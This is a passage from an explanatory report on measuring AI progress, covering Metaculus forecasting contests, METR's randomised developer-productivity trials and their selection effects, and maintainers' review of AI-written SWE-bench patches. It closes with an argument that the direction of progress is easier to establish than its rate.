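The people in the contest can change too. Metaculus chooses its Pros for their past results and clear explanations, but a weaker team would make the bots look better. If the Pros started using AI, the gap between them and the bots would understate the bots' progress. Metaculus could check for such changes by keeping several Pros from one season to the next and comparing them with the newcomers.

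*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares current AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, whom the Forecasting Research Institute last measured in 2024. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* reports that AI has not equalled its forecasters in work for clients, though the company admits that the sample is small. The company also points out that the Metaculus contest asks only short-term questions, so the results can't show how well AI forecasts events years away.

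Better scaffolds account for some of the bots' improvement. Metaculus runs its own bots each season with nearly the same prompt and changes mainly the model. The best of these came second out of 96 bots in mid-2025, but 18th out of 173 in spring 2026, as other developers' scaffolds improved. Metaculus's *FutureEval* (2026) estimates that a good scaffold helps about as much as nine months of progress in models. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts ordinary models about six months behind specialised forecasting systems.

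### Developers with and without AI

Researchers can also test whether AI helps people finish their own work faster. METR did this from February to June 2025 in a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 tasks from their own projects. The developers described each task before METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for it. This method avoids artificial tasks and automatic scorers, but the result depends on who takes part and which tasks they choose.

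*METR's developer productivity research* (2026) reports that tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, even though the developers believed it had sped them up. Asking people how much time AI saves them is therefore unreliable.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial (METR, 2026).

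| Group | Change in working time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The returning developers are a little like anchor models, because METR measured them twice. But they had gained experience with AI in the meantime, and some of the original group did not return. The two estimates differ by 37 percentage points, but the intervals are so wide that the real difference could be less than 10 points or more than 60.

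Selection effects make the second trial harder to interpret. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others.

Suppose AI cuts the time a developer spends on half of their tasks by 20% and on the other half by 60%. If all the tasks would take equally long without AI, the overall saving is 40%. If the developer submits only the first kind, the measured saving will be 20%. As AI improves, developers may hold back more of the tasks where it helps most, so the measured saving could stay the same while the true saving grows.

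Measuring how long tasks take has also become difficult, because developers often work on something else while an AI agent is busy. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and that its raw estimates of the speed-up are too low. It considers the data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up grew, and is redesigning the study.

Company records don't require volunteers, but they measure something different. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, analysed Anthropic's report that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa calculates that if the code is as good and as concise as before, coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. Others at METR disagree with the analysis. More code also doesn't necessarily mean more finished software. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) cites an Ars Technica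 report on a study in which a bottleneck in human review cancelled out the time saved on coding.

### Code that maintainers would accept

METR (2026) also studied whether AI code that passes SWE-bench Verified would be good enough for real projects. It recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects. They reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models for 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

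The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' approval rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the models' approval rates averaged 24 percentage points lower than their automatic scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

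Human review catches bad code that the tests accept, but this study could do little to correct for good code that the tests reject, because METR generally counted any change that failed the tests as a failure. That matters because OpenAI's audit had found many of SWE-bench Verified's tests too strict. However, when METR had maintainers check failed changes on 27 problems, they found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid change on only one problem.

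A constant 24-point gap between automatic scores and adjusted approval rates would not affect the trend, but the gap seems to have widened. METR's figures imply that automatic scores rose by about 28 points a year and adjusted approval rates by about 18, though the size of this difference depends on the analysis.

| Analysis | Points a year by which approval lagged | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
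| All five models, adjusted | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All five models, without the adjustment | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| Only models that were the best when released | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| Sphinx project only | 21.4 | 7.6 |
| scikit-learn project only | −12.1 | 10.0 |

On scikit-learn, approval rose faster than the automatic scores, though the margin of error is large. METR thinks the evidence that approval rose more slowly is weak.

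Approval rates can also miss real progress. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the approval rate hardly rose, but many more of the rejected changes passed the tests and failed only on code quality. The models had just one attempt and no feedback, so METR doesn't treat their rejection rate as a limit on what they could do.

The maintainers reviewed old and new models' work in one study, so a rise in standards over the years could not distort the comparison as it did on Chatbot Arena. A later study might lack this advantage, since maintainers' standards may shift as AI writes more of their projects' code. Including some of the old code changes in the new reviews would reveal such a shift.

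### Why direction is easier to establish than rate

At least some of the gains on benchmarks reflect real progress in AI. Models have solved problems that had no known answer, forecasting bots have caught up with professionals, and maintainers have approved more of the newer models' code. The developer trials also suggest progress, though they are weaker evidence. These results are more convincing together because their likely errors are different. For example, unreported failures can make AI look better at mathematics without affecting how much code maintainers approve.

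To show that AI has improved, researchers only need to rule out errors large enough to create the whole change. Sometimes they can do this without knowing an error's size. In METR's second trial, for instance, the missing tasks probably made AI's benefit look smaller, so they don't explain the apparent speed-up. To measure how fast AI is improving, researchers would need to know how large each error was and how it had changed.

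We can't use the different sources to correct one another's rates either. Spencer Jones knew how the errors in the positions of the Moon, the Sun and Mercury should compare, but no one knows how many points on Metaculus should correspond to 372 mathematical results, or how much time the same progress should save developers.

Different measures can also show progress at different times. Forecasting bots made no clear progress against the Pros between the summer of 2024 and the spring of 2025. Over the same nine months, METR's time horizons would have grown at least fivefold at the pace it measured for models released since 2024. The forecasting results are too noisy to rule out steady improvement, but they can't confirm the pace METR measured.
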